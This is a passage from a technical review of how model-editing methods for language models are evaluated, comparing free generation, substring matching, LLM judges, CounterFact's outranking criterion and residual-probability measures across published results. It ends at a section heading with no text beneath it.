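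The choice of scoring rule matters little for the lowest-scoring methods. After 1,000 edits, ROME scored at most 11.4% and MEMIT at most 5.8% under the usual procedure, so readers could already see that both had failed badly. The choice matters much more for FT-M and WISE. On Llama-3-8b, FT-M scored 92.5% under the usual procedure but 22.9% under free generation. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 80.2% and 19.5% respectively. FT-M also nearly wiped out the model's other knowledge, with a locality score of 0.4% on Llama-3-8b.

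To see how the losses build up, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch's score was high at first but fell sharply as later batches were added, and the later batches scored lower even when first tested. MEMIT did better with larger batches, and best when it made all its edits at once, while FT-M did worse with larger batches. No combination of method and batch size reached 30% on Llama-3-8b after 1,000 edits.

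### What the failed answers contain

A model can fail a free-generation test after giving the right answer, as the replies about Röntgen and April Fools' Day showed. Yang and colleagues blame such errors for most of the collapse of GRACE and WISE.

Their controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8b support this for WISE but not for GRACE. With the instruction in the prompt, as in the main test, 48.2% of the WISE-edited models began with an answer that the judge accepted, but only 10.8% gave an acceptable reply as a whole. Later text therefore spoiled more than three quarters of the accepted openings. The judge accepted only 0.3% of GRACE's openings, so there were almost no correct answers for later text to spoil.

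When the prompt had no instruction, the judge accepted 99.2% of GRACE's openings. GRACE stores its corrections in a codebook of the model's internal states, and adding an instruction changes those states. With the instruction, the model probably no longer retrieved the stored correction and answered from its original weights. Repairing GRACE would therefore require work on when the correction applies, and teaching the model to stop on time would help very little.

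Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, describe failures in which the edited model still gives the original answer. Their method edits the model, then trains it further by rewarding good answers among those it writes freely. One part of the reward favours answers without extra material. When they removed it, the share of successful edits on CounterFact fell from 67.1% to 56.1%, and some models padded their replies, for instance by giving both the old fact and the new one. Another part favours consistent answers. Removing that part lowered the share to 51.6%, and models often stated the new answer and immediately retracted it.

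Both failures came from deliberately weakened versions of the method, and Li and colleagues don't count how many replies contained the original answer. But the examples show that a model that produces the new answer by itself can still easily produce the original.

### Why a failed edit needn't mean that the original answer survived

A verdict of "incorrect" can mean that the model gave the new answer twice, named a third person, wrote nonsense or returned to its original answer. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the judge is given the question, the target and the reply, but not the original answer. Its verdicts therefore don't show how many of the 61.5% of edits that failed on Llama-2-7b-chat did so because the model returned to its original answer.

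The collapse after 1,000 edits is an even weaker sign of survival, since with most of the methods the models lost unrelated facts too.

QAEdit is also limited because it keeps only questions that the unedited model got wrong, so most of its edits correct errors. A model that names the wrong husband for Grete Stern may have no firmly stored answer for the edit to remove, and it might give a different name if the question were reworded. Error correction is worth testing because developers care about it, but success at it is poor evidence that a method can overwrite a firmly stored fact.

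For some of the questions, the edit may have taught the model a fact it already had. The judge's instructions are to reject a repeated answer, and the unedited model also has to stop by itself. It could therefore have failed the first test because it gave the right answer and then rambled. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

CounterFact comes closer to testing overwriting because it replaces true facts with false ones. Free-generation scores are higher on CounterFact (55.7%) than on QAEdit (38.9%), whereas they should be lower if well-known facts strongly resisted replacement. This comparison is only suggestive because the benchmarks also differ in question phrasing and the kind of answer required.

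### Exact match, substring match and judges

When a model writes freely, a person or a program has to judge whether its text contains the right answer. Exact match is easy to compute, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

Substring match, which MQuAKE and RippleEdits use, checks whether the target appears anywhere in a fixed number of generated tokens. Pohl and colleagues checked this rule by hand on 200 test cases. They edited two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and let them write 64 tokens per prompt. Human raters then judged whether the model's first answer was correct.

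The rule seldom missed a correct answer when the model could write at least ten tokens. False positives were the larger problem, and they increased when the text was longer than about 30 tokens. In one case, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the target was "Rome". The model wrote about his years in the Italian Parliament and later gave Rome as his birthplace, which the rule counted as correct. In another, the question was about the main mineral in lithium batteries. The rule ignored the opening word "Lithium" because of its capital letter, but matched a mention of lithium salts in the next sentence.

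The 200 cases can't be used to estimate a general error rate. Pohl and colleagues chose 150 of them because at least one method had produced its first match in the second half of the text, where accidental matches are likely. That selection makes sense for their purpose, which was to see how longer outputs affect the score.

Substring match has a more basic defect for research on overwriting. A reply passes if it gives both the original answer and the new one, or if it gives the new answer and then retracts it. Li and colleagues saw these failures when they weakened their reward.

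An LLM judge can catch such replies if it is capable enough. Pohl and colleagues compared two judges and substring matching against their human raters on the first 24 tokens of GPT-J's replies.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-32B as judge | Substring match |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 62.5% | 90.3% | 88.2% |
| CounterFact | 64.7% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| MQuAKE | 65.4% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| RippleEdits | 75.7% | 90.3% | 89.6% |

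The larger judge agreed with the humans slightly more often than substring match did, and the smaller judge did much worse than both. The cut-off at 24 tokens favours substring match, because false positives start to rise only after that point. Yang and colleagues also say they checked GPT-4o-mini against human judgment and found it better than exact match, but they give no figures.

The choice between exact match and a judge can change how methods compare. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit scored higher with the judge (84.4%) than with exact match (78.0%), while RLEdit scored lower with the judge (58.9%) than with exact match (72.5%). RLEdit's lead over UltraEdit was 14 points with exact match and 2.3 points with the judge.

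RLEdit's scores are odd because at least 13.6% of its edits must have passed exact match but failed the judge, and a reply that exactly matches the target should pass both. The two tests probably scored different amounts of text. Gu and colleagues reused the judge instructions from Yang and colleagues, including the rule against repeated answers, so a model that gave the target and kept going could pass exact match but fail the judge.

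Gu and colleagues object that a judge has to compare a target of fewer than five tokens with a reply of up to 512. The judge may mark a long reply incorrect for many reasons unrelated to the edited fact, but the long reply is also what a user would receive. An evaluator can address both points by asking the judge for separate verdicts on the first answer and the whole reply, and by having it note whether the original answer appears anywhere. Gu and colleagues also object that a judge has only the text and can't verify that the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model. This is true, but exact match and substring match have the same limitation.

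Gu and colleagues estimate 651 minutes for a judge, but they ran 100 requests in parallel. If they scaled the time up in proportion, the real wait was six or seven minutes, so time is a weaker objection than it first appears. That wait is bearable for the final test of a method, though not for every experiment along the way.

### How far newer methods have closed the gap

Researchers have since designed methods with free generation in mind, and at least one comes close to 100% on the edit prompt. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached that score with ordinary fine-tuning, which the field had long treated as a weak baseline.

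Existing editing code trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Normal fine-tuning passes through the whole set of examples several times. Switching to this order and changing nothing else raised FT-M's score for 1,000 zsRE edits from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B and from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Under the old order, later edits had damaged earlier ones. After the model was trained on the last of five groups of facts, the success rate was 96% for that group and 51% for the first.

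Their full method, LocFT-BF, also trains on several facts at a time and changes only one weight matrix or one layer. To choose where to edit, they tried 160 locations in the Llama model alone. Almost all of them gave near-perfect success on the edit prompt, so the choice depended mainly on how well the model handled paraphrases and kept its general abilities.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also added an end-of-text token to the training targets for every method they tested. This change addresses the largest loss in the earlier controlled comparisons. Previous implementations had left the token out, so nothing in the training examples marked where the answer should stop. Adding it was not enough to fix the older methods. After 3,000 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit scored 64.5% on the Llama model but only 3.3% on Mistral-7B and 2.7% on the Qwen model.

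EtCon edits a model in two stages. In the first, Li and colleagues fine-tune a few feed-forward layers on reasoning the model wrote itself, with the new answer replacing the old conclusion, and limit how far any one edit can shift the probabilities. In the second, the model writes several complete answers to each question, and reinforcement learning strengthens those that score above the group's average. The model therefore trains under nearly the same conditions as in the test, although GPT-4.1 graded the final answers and training used simpler, rule-based rewards.

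The table compares the two methods on the models and benchmarks they share, after 3,000 edits for LocFT-BF and 1,000 for EtCon. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and model | LocFT-BF, edit prompt | LocFT-BF, paraphrase | EtCon, edit prompt | EtCon, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.97 | 75.83 | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.87 | 74.37 | 69.4 | 60.8 |
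| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.73 | 33.23 | 67.1 | 53.4 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.73 | 11.77 | 59.6 | 43.2 |

LocFT-BF has almost closed the gap on the edit prompt, but its scores fall steeply on paraphrases. With the Qwen model on CounterFact, it gave the new answer nearly every time on the training wording, but about one time in eight when the paraphrase began with unrelated text. On QAEdit, which Yang, Tang and colleagues tried with a different Qwen model, it scored 96.3% on the edit prompt and 40.7% on paraphrases. In their largest run, with 100,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B, the scores were 99.8% and 57.6%.

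LocFT-BF outperforms its rivals partly because it trains on all the facts together, repeatedly. A method for edits that arrive one at a time can't do this. Yang, Tang and colleagues respond that a developer can add each new fact to the collection and fine-tune again, or save up several facts first. At their reported speed of 0.27 seconds per edit for the Llama model, a new run over 3,000 facts would take about 13 minutes, so this is practical unless an update has to take effect immediately.

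EtCon's scores on the edit prompt are lower, ranging from 59.6% to 75.1% across three benchmarks and two models. Extending the run from 1,000 to 3,000 zsRE edits reduced the Llama result from 73.5% to 58.2%. EtCon usually beat its competitors by a wide margin. The exception was CounterFact on the Llama model, where it scored 67.1% and AlphaEdit scored 61.0%.

Li and colleagues also added the second stage of EtCon to other editing methods. On zsRE with the Llama model, this raised FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9% and AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%, but the unedited model only from 2.8% to 5.2%. They conclude that the edits had stored the new facts but the models had failed to use them.

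That reading is plausible, but the second stage also trains on the target answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes writes, and an unedited model almost never writes the target. The edit may have only made the new answer frequent enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it, in which case much of the learning happened in the second stage. The second stage did not help when an edit had badly damaged the model. AlphaEdit scored zero on QAEdit with the Qwen model both before and after that stage.

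The table can't show which of the two methods is better, because "free generation" isn't a single standard test. For AlphaEdit on zsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues reported a score of 18.7% after 1,000 edits. Yang, Tang and colleagues reported 64.5% after 3,000 edits, and Gu and colleagues reported 78.0% or 84.4% after 1,000 edits, depending on the grader. The number of edits can't explain these differences, since the longest run scored in the middle. The experiments differed in how many edits they made at once, whether the targets included an end-of-text token, and how they graded the replies. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much safer than comparisons between papers. All of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024.

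## Counting an edit as a success when the new answer outranks the original

CounterFact's efficacy score doesn't require the edited model to write anything. The evaluator reads off the probabilities of two given answers and counts the edit as a success if

P(new answer | edit prompt) > P(original answer | edit prompt)

For this criterion, the original answer is the true object in the CounterFact record, whether or not the model would have given it. Meng and colleagues introduced the criterion in 2022, and researchers still use it in 2026.

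### Why the rule compares two answers

Meng and colleagues wanted to measure significant changes to a model, so they chose false objects that the model initially rated less likely than the true ones. Before editing, GPT-J preferred the false object in only 16.3% of cases. If it prefers the false object in nearly every case afterwards, the edits must have reversed the order in most of them.

The other two scores compare the same two objects. An edit passes on paraphrases if the new object again outranks the true one, and on neighborhood prompts if the true object still outranks the new one.

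Before the edit, the false objects rank well below the true ones, but the difference in probability is small. It averaged 4.8 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 7.2 in GPT-J, probably because these models spread their probability over many continuations and gave even the true object a low probability. An edit can therefore count as a success after shifting only a few hundredths of probability.

### What a pass leaves out

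Suppose that after the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the model gives "English" a probability of 0.04 and "French" 0.03. The edit counts as a full success, but a sampled answer will be neither "English" nor "French" 93% of the time. Greedy decoding returns "English" only if no other token has a probability above 0.04.

The table compares this case with four others, all with invented numbers.

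| Situation after the edit | English | French | Everything else | Lead of English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer is likely | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.01 | Pass |
| The two answers are almost level | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.02 | Pass |
| English dominates | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 | Pass |
| Both answers have almost vanished | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.999997 | 0.000001 | Pass |
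| French is just ahead | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 | −0.01 | Fail |

The rule ignores all answers other than the new and original ones, the size of the new answer's lead, and how high the two probabilities are. The edit in the first row passes, yet a model with the failing edit would say "English" ten times as often under sampling.

A pass is weak evidence that the edit installed the new answer, and even weaker evidence that it removed the original.

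### The magnitude score

Efficacy magnitude restores some of this information. It is the average of P(new answer) − P(original answer) over all edits. Meng and colleagues also computed it for paraphrases. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL, with the share of passes in percent and the average lead in percentage points. KE is an early hypernetwork method.

| Method | Edit prompt, passes | Edit prompt, average lead | Paraphrases, passes | Paraphrases, average lead |
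|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | −4.8 | 24.7 | −5.0 |
| KE | 84.3 | 33.9 | 75.4 | 14.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 12.2 |
| FT+L | 99.1 | 91.5 | 48.7 | 28.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 87.9 | 46.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 97.9 | 96.4 | 62.7 |

MEND and FT+L have the same pass rate on the edit prompt, but the new answer's average lead over the original differs by about 20 points between them. On paraphrases, MEND passes more often than FT+L, but its average lead is less than half as large.

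The magnitude also gives a minimum for how often an edit worked well. Let M be the average lead and s the share of edits with a lead above 0.5. Those edits contribute at most 1 each to the average, and the others at most 0.5, so

M ≤ s + (1 − s)/2, which gives s ≥ 2M − 1

For ROME on the edit prompt, the new answer has a probability above 0.5 in at least 95.8% of cases. If that is the probability of the whole answer, each of its tokens must also have a probability above 0.5 given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding will produce the answer. ROME's perfect pass rate on GPT-2 XL therefore isn't just the result of a lenient rule. The lower bound is only 41.8% for MEND and 25.4% for ROME on paraphrases, where ROME's pass rate is 96.4%, though the true shares may be higher.

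The probabilities of the new and original answers can't add up to more than 1, so the original answer's average probability is at most (1 − M)/2. For ROME, that limit is about 1% on the edit prompt and 19% on paraphrases.

The magnitude is still an average, and it doesn't show how high either probability is. In the table of invented cases, the leads of 0.01 and 0.02 look alike, although one model almost never gives either answer and the other always gives one of the two. Publishing both average probabilities would distinguish these cases.

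The score is still not routinely reported alongside the pass rate. None of the four 2026 papers discussed below gives it in its main results. It would be more useful now than in 2022, because pass rates no longer distinguish the best methods. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.90% on CounterFact for its own method and 99.79% for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and describes efficacy as close to saturated. The difference is about one edit in a thousand.

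### Answers of different lengths

When the two answers differ in length, which one ranks higher can depend on how the evaluator combines the token probabilities. Adding their logarithms gives the log probability of the whole answer. Dividing that sum by the number of tokens, known as length normalization, keeps long answers from ranking lower merely because they are long.

Suppose an edit changes a person's employer from Harvard to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For simplicity, each word is one token and logarithms are natural.

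| Answer | Token probabilities | Summed log probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard (original) | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (new) | 0.01, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | −4.81 | −1.20 |

The model is about 25 times as likely to write "Harvard" as the full new name, so the original ranks far higher by the sum. But the edit passes when answers are ranked by the average, because the three easily predicted tokens after "Massachusetts" raise the new answer's average, much as they raised the token match ratio in the Watts Humphrey example.

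Summing has its own bias toward shorter answers. Each extra token can only lower an answer's probability, so "New York City" can never score higher than "New York", however strong the edit. But the sum corresponds to what the model would write, and it is what the inequality at the start of this section literally compares. The two methods always agree when both answers have the same number of tokens.

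### The same edits under three scoring rules

Pohl and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule changes which method looks best. They drew 2,048 records from each of four benchmarks and made the edits in batches of 16 on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They tested MEMIT, LoRA (which trains small added matrices), and two methods that don't change the model's weights. The in-context editor puts all the edited facts from a batch into the prompt, while the context-retriever adds only the four that best match the question.

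CounterFact was the only benchmark that allowed all three rules to be applied, because only its records consistently supply an alternative answer. In the table, "Top prediction" is the token match ratio under teacher forcing, and "Generation" checks whether the target appears in 20 freely generated tokens.

| Model | Rule | MEMIT | In-context | Context-retriever | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
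| GPT-J | Outranking | 0.866 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.688 | 0.614 |
| GPT-J | Top prediction | 0.312 | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.356 | 0.095 |
| GPT-J | Generation | 0.462 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.442 | 0.200 |
| GPT-2 XL | Outranking | 0.779 | 0.745 | 0.766 | 0.680 | 0.596 |
| GPT-2 XL | Top prediction | 0.205 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.234 | 0.072 |
| GPT-2 XL | Generation | 0.313 | 0.404 | 0.444 | 0.291 | 0.135 |

On both models, MEMIT ranks first by the outranking criterion and last by top prediction. Pohl and colleagues write that it also ranks last by generation, but LoRA scores slightly lower in their results, so MEMIT is third of four.

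#### Scores that mix edited and unrelated facts

The unedited GPT-J scores 0.614 by the outranking criterion. This can't be its efficacy, because Meng and colleagues measured 16.3% for the same model on edit prompts. They also measured 18.6% on paraphrases and 83.0% on neighborhood prompts. Pohl and colleagues publish one accuracy for the whole CounterFact benchmark, and they list paraphrases, neighborhood prompts and "attribute" prompts among its test cases. An attribute prompt asks about another subject that really does have the new object, such as Salvador Dalí, who worked in Paris.

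The published figure is therefore almost certainly an average over prompts about both edited and unrelated facts. If the unedited model does as well on attribute prompts as on neighborhood prompts, a score of 0.614 implies that about a third of the test cases concern the edited fact. The same calculation for GPT-2 XL, using the 24.7% and 78.1% that Meng and colleagues measured, also gives about a third.

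On this mix of prompts, an editor that got every prompt about the edited fact right and left everything else untouched would score about 0.89 by the outranking criterion but only about 0.4 by top prediction. The second score would be low because GPT-J seldom ranked the benchmark's answers to the unrelated prompts first, even before editing. Since most of MEMIT's fall from 0.866 to 0.312 would occur even with a perfect editor, 0.312 is not the share of edits that worked.

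The mix of prompt types may also explain why MEMIT drops to last place. Putting edited facts into the prompt can pull the model's answers about other subjects towards the new objects. This lowers the score more under the outranking criterion, where the unedited GPT-J passes 83% of the neighborhood prompts, than under top prediction, where it already fails most of them. In separate tests of general language ability, Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT disrupted the models least. Its first place may therefore owe as much to leaving other facts unchanged as to installing new ones. Separate scores for each type of prompt would show whether it does.

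#### How far the rankings depend on the rule

Pohl and colleagues found that most rankings agreed across scoring rules, but the exceptions extended beyond CounterFact. On MQuAKE with GPT-J, the in-context editor scores higher than the context-retriever by top prediction (0.345 to 0.330) but lower by generation (0.198 to 0.213). LoRA leads MEMIT by top prediction (0.300 to 0.211) but trails it by generation (0.133 to 0.153). On RippleEdits, no editor outscores the unedited GPT-J by generation. Part of that benchmark consists of questions that the unedited model, by design, already answers correctly.

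Pohl and colleagues varied the number of simultaneous edits from 1 to 2,048 and scored CounterFact only by whether the new answer outranked the original. MEMIT scored highest on GPT-J at every batch size, but they warn that this rule may have favoured it. At 2,048 edits, LoRA (0.486) and the in-context editor (0.581) both scored below the unedited model.

### The rule in papers from 2026

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models with several methods, fine-tuned them on other tasks and checked which edits survived. They counted an edit as a success on CounterFact if the new answer outranked the original, but used a different rule for zsRE. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate by 30.1 points on zsRE but by only 4.8 points on CounterFact. They think the difference in scoring is the likely reason. A new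 answer whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 still passes on CounterFact if the original answer has a probability of 0.03.

Their explanation doesn't cover AlphaEdit on Llama 2, where success fell by 49.5 points on CounterFact and 38.3 on zsRE, again after 10,000 edits and LoRA fine-tuning. The outranking criterion hides damage only while the original answer still ranks below the new one.

Cheng and colleagues also introduce the Edit Flip Ratio, the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning. On CounterFact, it has the same weakness as the underlying test, which checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the original. An edit can flip after a trivial change if the new answer led by only 0.04 to 0.03. But if the new answer's probability drops from 0.95 to 0.05, the edit doesn't count as flipped as long as the original answer's probability is lower still.

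#### Scores that a coin could produce

FisherEdit's CounterFact results also appear to use the outranking criterion, because efficacy and specificity add up to about 100 for many of the methods. Meng and colleagues' results show the same pattern for the unedited GPT-2 XL (22.2 + 78.1) and GPT-J (16.3 + 83.0). Both scores compare the probabilities of the new and original answers, but efficacy counts the cases where the new answer is more probable, while specificity counts those where the original is.

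After 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang, Fu and colleagues measured pairs of scores that each sum to about 100: 21.84 and 78.13 for GRACE, 48.00 and 52.52 for MEMIT, and 48.41 and 51.05 for MEND. These sums would be a remarkable coincidence under top prediction or free generation, where a ruined model scores close to zero on both measures. MEND on the Qwen model is an exception, with about 1% on both measures. A model so damaged that it no longer produces valid probabilities could fail both comparisons.

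GRACE's figures are close to those of a model that the edits barely affected, and MEMIT's are close to chance. If an edited model no longer links subjects to objects, the new answer should outrank the original about half the time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT scored at most 0.2% under free generation after 1,000 successive edits. A score of 48% by the outranking criterion is compatible with the same collapse.

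A combined score can make this worse. Yang, Fu and colleagues average efficacy, generalization and specificity, which gives MEMIT 49.39 and GRACE 42.04 on the Llama model. A model that guessed at random on every prompt would average 50, more than an unedited model. The harmonic mean that Meng and colleagues use has the same defect, since the unedited GPT-2 XL scores 30.5 and random guessing would again score 50.

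#### Other scores beside the pass rate

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edit the learned lookup table that some recent models attach to short sequences of tokens. On CounterFact, they raised efficacy in LongCat-Flash-Lite from 9.5% to 99.5%. The unedited model's specificity was 86.8%. Its efficacy and specificity again add up to nearly 100%, so the paper probably counts success by the same rule.

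Cai and colleagues also report a consistency score that Meng and colleagues devised for freely written text. It compares the words the edited model uses about the subject with those in reference texts about subjects that really have the new object. The score rose only from 15.0 to 16.1, while efficacy rose by 90 points. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised consistency from 31.9 to 41.9. Word overlap is a crude measure, but such a small rise is little evidence that the model's ordinary writing about the subject had changed. A version of KE trained for CounterFact reached 99.9% efficacy in GPT-2 XL, with an average lead of 97.0 points, yet consistency fell from 31.9 to 24.5 and the model's text became highly repetitive.

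*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two success rates for 2,000 MEMIT edits to an OLMo-2 model. On the edit prompts, ES, the usual abbreviation for the outranking score, is 96.1%, while a separate efficacy figure is 83.0%. The corresponding figures on paraphrases are 83.1% and 44.3%. The lower figure in each pair probably requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction. If so, the outranking criterion adds 13 percentage points on the edit prompts and 39 on paraphrases. Meng and colleagues had also found that the new answer's lead over the original was much smaller on paraphrases.

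### When a contest between two answers is useful

The best argument for the rule is that it directly tests how probable the original answer still is, which token match ratios and most free-generation scores don't measure. A failure is informative because it means the original is at least as probable as the new answer.

Cheng and colleagues' results for AlphaEdit show the value of comparing the new answer with the original. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate from 100% to 21.92%, close to the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues measured for the unedited model. The old preferences had evidently returned. After the same number of edits and full fine-tuning, Llama 2's rate fell from 99.10% to 48.60%, which suggests that neither answer was reliably ahead. Under a score based only on whether the output matched the target, both results would count simply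 as failed edits.

The comparison also avoids disputes over how a model words its answer or where the answer ends, since the evaluator supplies both answers. It is most useful for measuring locality in small models. GPT-J so rarely ranks the benchmark's answer first that a top-prediction score starts too low to fall much after an edit, whereas the outranking score starts at 83%.

Comparison with earlier work is a weaker reason to keep the rule. Scores from two papers can be compared when both papers use the same records and prompts, combine token probabilities in the same way and make similar numbers of edits. Even then, the comparison is informative only if the scores are well below 100%, and the leading methods no longer score that low on the edit prompt.

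Evaluators who want to keep the old score can also publish the two probabilities it compares, which they have already computed. From the same run of the model, they can report whether each token of the new answer was the top prediction.

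## The probability that remains on the original answer

A greedy answer doesn't show how probable the runner-up was. An edited model that gives the new answer, "English", a probability of 0.51 and the original answer, "French", 0.49 writes the same reply as one that gives them 0.999 and 0.0001. If both answers are single tokens, a correct greedy reply guarantees only that the original answer has a probability of at most one half.

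When answers are longer than one token, greedy decoding can produce the new answer even if the original is more probable. Suppose the new answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the original's have 0.45 and 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with the new answer's first token, because 0.5 is greater than 0.45, and then completes the new answer. But the new answer as a whole has a probability of 0.30 and the original has 0.405, so sampling returns the original more often.

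### Residual probability, rank and likelihood margin

The residual probability, P(original | q), is the probability that the edited model still assigns to the original answer. It is the most direct of the three measures because it equals the share of random samples that would begin with that answer. It covers only one wording of the answer, so it may understate how often the model gives the original fact.

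The original answer's rank is its place when all possible next tokens are sorted by probability. An answer in second place can have a probability of 0.49 or 0.0001, so rank poorly predicts how often sampling would return the original answer. Rank is still useful for checking whether the original remains the model's main alternative to the new answer. For answers of several tokens, an evaluator can in practice rank only the first token, and this doesn't help when both answers start with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do.

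The likelihood margin compares the two answers on a logarithmic scale:

Δ = log P(new | q) − log P(original | q)

A positive margin means that the edit meets the outranking criterion, and its size measures by how much. Gu and colleagues use the model's own answer before the edit as the original, so their margins avoid the mismatch between CounterFact's recorded answers and what the model would have said.

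The margin also limits the residual probability. Write r for the residual probability. The new answer then has a probability of r × e^Δ, and the two together can't exceed 1, so

r ≤ 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

A large margin in favor of the new answer proves that little probability remains on the original answer for that prompt, as long as neither answer is the beginning of the other and the margin uses whole-answer probabilities without length normalization. Both answers may be unlikely, so a small margin doesn't prove that much probability remains on the original.

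### What a margin of 2.95 means

For 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gu and colleagues report mean margins of 14.40 with AlphaEdit, 8.17 with RLEdit and 2.95 with UltraEdit. With natural logarithms, a margin of 2.95 means odds of e^2.95, or about 19 to 1, in favour of the new answer. If the new and original answers were the only two possible, the original would keep about 5% of the probability.

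An answer with probability r has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n independent samples. For r = 0.05 and 20 samples, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The table applies the same calculation to all the margins, including those on paraphrases, under the simplifying assumptions that every edit has the average margin and only two answers are possible.

| Method and prompt | Mean margin | Odds for the new answer | Share left to the original | Chance of seeing it in 20 samples |
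|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, edit prompt | 14.40 | 1.8 million to 1 | 0.00006% | 0.001% |
| AlphaEdit, paraphrase | 10.94 | 56,000 to 1 | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| RLEdit, edit prompt | 8.17 | 3,500 to 1 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| RLEdit, paraphrase | 6.65 | 770 to 1 | 0.13% | 2.6% |
| UltraEdit, edit prompt | 2.95 | 19 to 1 | 5.0% | 64% |
| UltraEdit, paraphrase | 0.99 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% | 99.8% |

The methods differ far more in the probability they leave on the original answer than in efficacy. With teacher forcing, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit scored within about six points of each other on this model, but the odds against the original answer differ by a factor of almost 100,000. After a typical AlphaEdit edit, the model seems to have practically no chance of giving the original answer to the edit prompt, while after a typical UltraEdit edit, someone could still get it by asking the same question a few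 dozen times.

These chances also depend on how the software samples. The table assumes a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For single-token answers, a temperature of T divides the margin by T, so halving the temperature squares the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, UltraEdit's odds of 19 to 1 become about 365 to 1, and the chance of seeing the original answer in 20 samples falls from 64% to about 5%. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9, an original answer left with 5% would never appear if the new answer had the other 95%.

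### What an average margin hides

The assumption that the model can return only the new answer or the original is wrong for many of these edits. UltraEdit's edited model wrote the exact target in only 58.5% of cases and wrote something else first in the rest. So 5% is the highest probability the original answer could have after an edit with a margin of 2.95. The margin would be the same if the new answer had a probability of 0.019 and the original 0.001, and sampling would then almost never return either.

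The spread between edits matters even more. Suppose half the edits have a margin of 8.00 and the other half have a margin of −2.10. The mean is again 2.95, but in the second half the original answer holds 89% of the probability shared by the two answers. Its average share over all edits is therefore 45% instead of 5%. Yet the average chance that it appears at least once in 20 samples falls from 64% to about 50%, because it almost never appears for half the edits and almost always appears for the other half.

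AlphaEdit's large mean is compatible with a similar split. The LLM judge rejected 15.6% of its answers on the edit prompt. If the original answer was still more probable than the new one in all those cases, with a margin of −2, the other edits would need an average margin of only 17.4 to bring the mean to 14.40. The share of edits with a residual probability above, say, 1% would show whether there is such a split, and an evaluator who has computed the margins already has the numbers needed to calculate it.

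Another problem is that editing can change how a model words its answers. Gu and colleagues also measured how much the log probability of the model's pre-edit answer changed on unrelated questions, where it should have stayed the same. The average absolute change was 6.32 with AlphaEdit, 4.71 with RLEdit and 2.46 with UltraEdit. A change of 6.32 multiplies or divides a probability by about 560. But the share of unrelated questions that the judge marked correct fell only from 44.4% to 42.1% after AlphaEdit. The edits probably changed the wording of answers and the model's confidence in them more often than the facts.

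The fall in an original answer's probability may come from a broader change that also affects unrelated questions. If an original answer becomes 500 times less likely, but answers to unrelated questions change just as much, the fall is weak evidence that the edit removed that fact in particular. An evaluator can check this by comparing the fall on edited questions with the signed change on unrelated ones. Gu and colleagues report absolute changes, which don't show whether the unrelated answers became more or less likely.

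### Reading the probability or drawing samples

An evaluator with access to the model's weights can compute the residual probability in a single run by scoring the original answer. Sampling takes much longer, because an evaluator needs about 3/r samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability r at least once. That is 59 samples for 5%, 299 for 1% and more than 10,000 for the share implied by RLEdit's mean margin. If the original answer doesn't appear in twenty samples, that is therefore poor evidence that it is gone.

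Sampling has the advantage of catching the original fact in any wording. A judge reading 100 samples would count "MIT", "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and "the institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts", whereas the probability of a fixed string covers only one of them. Sampling also catches replies that give the new answer first and the original later. It is best to use both measurements, because measuring the probability directly can detect small values and sampling can find unexpected wordings.

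### Original answers to questions that build on the edited fact

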